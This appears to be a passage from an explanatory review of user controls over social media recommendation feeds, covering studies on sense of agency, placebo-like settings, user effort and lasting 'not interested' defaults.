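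*EmoTrack* (Zhang, 2024) presents an app that leaves the feed and the pictures unchanged. It categorises the YouTube videos people have watched and charts them alongside their own records of their mood. An evaluation with thirteen people found that the app could help them reflect on how videos affected them. People who suspect that their feed follows their mood could use an app like this to check their memory against a record.

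### Is feeling in control the same as having it?

*Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026), the TikTok study that measured sense of agency most directly, changed how videos loaded and played but not which videos appeared. Twenty people aged 21 to 28 scrolled through their own TikTok feeds on a tablet in a laboratory. Each person tried four versions in varying order, spending between 4 and 12 minutes on each: the normal feed, one that stopped after a fixed number of videos until the person chose to load more, one that left each video paused until the person tapped it, and one that combined both changes.

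After each version, participants filled in a questionnaire on their sense of agency and guessed how long they had been scrolling.

| Version | Sense of agency | Average overestimate of time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal feed | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| "Load more" | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Tap to play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Only the two versions with tapping significantly raised participants' sense of agency. In every version, participants overestimated how long they had been scrolling. The researchers suggest this is because a rapid run of unrelated videos feels busy and fragmented. The estimates varied greatly between people, so the drop in the last two rows is only suggestive.

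Even so, participants preferred "load more". Having to tap each video spoiled the experience for people who had come to TikTok, as one put it, "to let myself be carried along". Some people scroll to give up control for a while, and a design that repeatedly makes them choose may annoy them even if they score higher on the questionnaire.

Tapping lets people control when a video starts, but not which videos TikTok picks. Their overall sense of agency still rose by about 0.7 points, so someone could feel much more in control of a feed that is just as likely to show them a painful video.

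In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave people a social media feed with settings that supposedly adjusted it. Some settings worked and others acted at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, people often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random.

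Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a control works. A platform could add sliders that users like and leave the feed almost unchanged. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which companies point to features that few people use while keeping their profitable ranking as it is. Compass users may have felt more in control partly because the tool kept telling them it was adjusting their feed, although their feed did change.

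The placebo effect has some value, because a person who feels less helpless may have a better evening. But it wouldn't help someone whose feed keeps showing them posts about eating disorders, and they might conclude that they had used the settings wrongly. People can also fail to notice the change when a control does work.

Mozilla included a button that did nothing and compared people's recommendations, while Vaccaro and colleagues included settings that did nothing and compared people's satisfaction. A single trial could combine these approaches by giving some people a working control, some a fake one and some none, then recording both their feeds and their moods. If the working and fake controls improved mood equally, the benefit would come from the feeling of control, but if only the working one did, it would come from the change in the feed.

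### Should users have to do the work?

Even controls that work require effort. One workshop participant resented having to "filter your content for yourself" when the software was supposed to send relevant posts. The effort is hardest for people who are already struggling, since they have to spot the problem, find the right setting and keep using it while they feel low. Milton and colleagues found that trying to remove harmful posts left participants emotionally exhausted. A platform that offers only controls may help confident users most.

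El Malki and colleagues found the same problem in a group that was unusually comfortable with technology. One participant was "very happy" with the tool's limits on politics but said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control". That participant suggested letting people state their main wishes and having the software learn the rest. This is also more practical for platforms, because running a large language model on every post would be slow and expensive.

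Changing the default feed would reach everyone, including people who never open a settings page. But a default applies one judgement to all of them, and that judgement can be wrong. The filter that hid toxic posts worsened people's symptoms, and they didn't notice that anything had changed. People who had switched on a control themselves would at least know what to switch off. Defaults also can't easily accommodate people whose needs change, such as the teenager who found self-harm posts validating at 13 and distressing years later.

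Platforms could combine the two approaches by treating "not interested" as a lasting instruction by default, which stands until the user cancels it, instead of as one more signal that later watch time can outweigh. Compass does something similar by continuing to act on a stated wish even when the person's viewing conflicts with it. On TikTok, by contrast, watching a rejected topic again brought it back in a third of the audit's runs.

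A lasting instruction would suit some requests better than others. Someone who rejects cooking videos in a bad week may want them back in a month, and would have to remember to change the setting. For a theme such as self-harm, gambling or dieting, hiding a few videos by mistake would probably harm the user less than showing the theme again during a lapse. When someone rejects a video, a platform could therefore ask whether to hide only that video, the subject for now, or the subject until they change the setting. This adds a step, but only when the person has already stopped to act.
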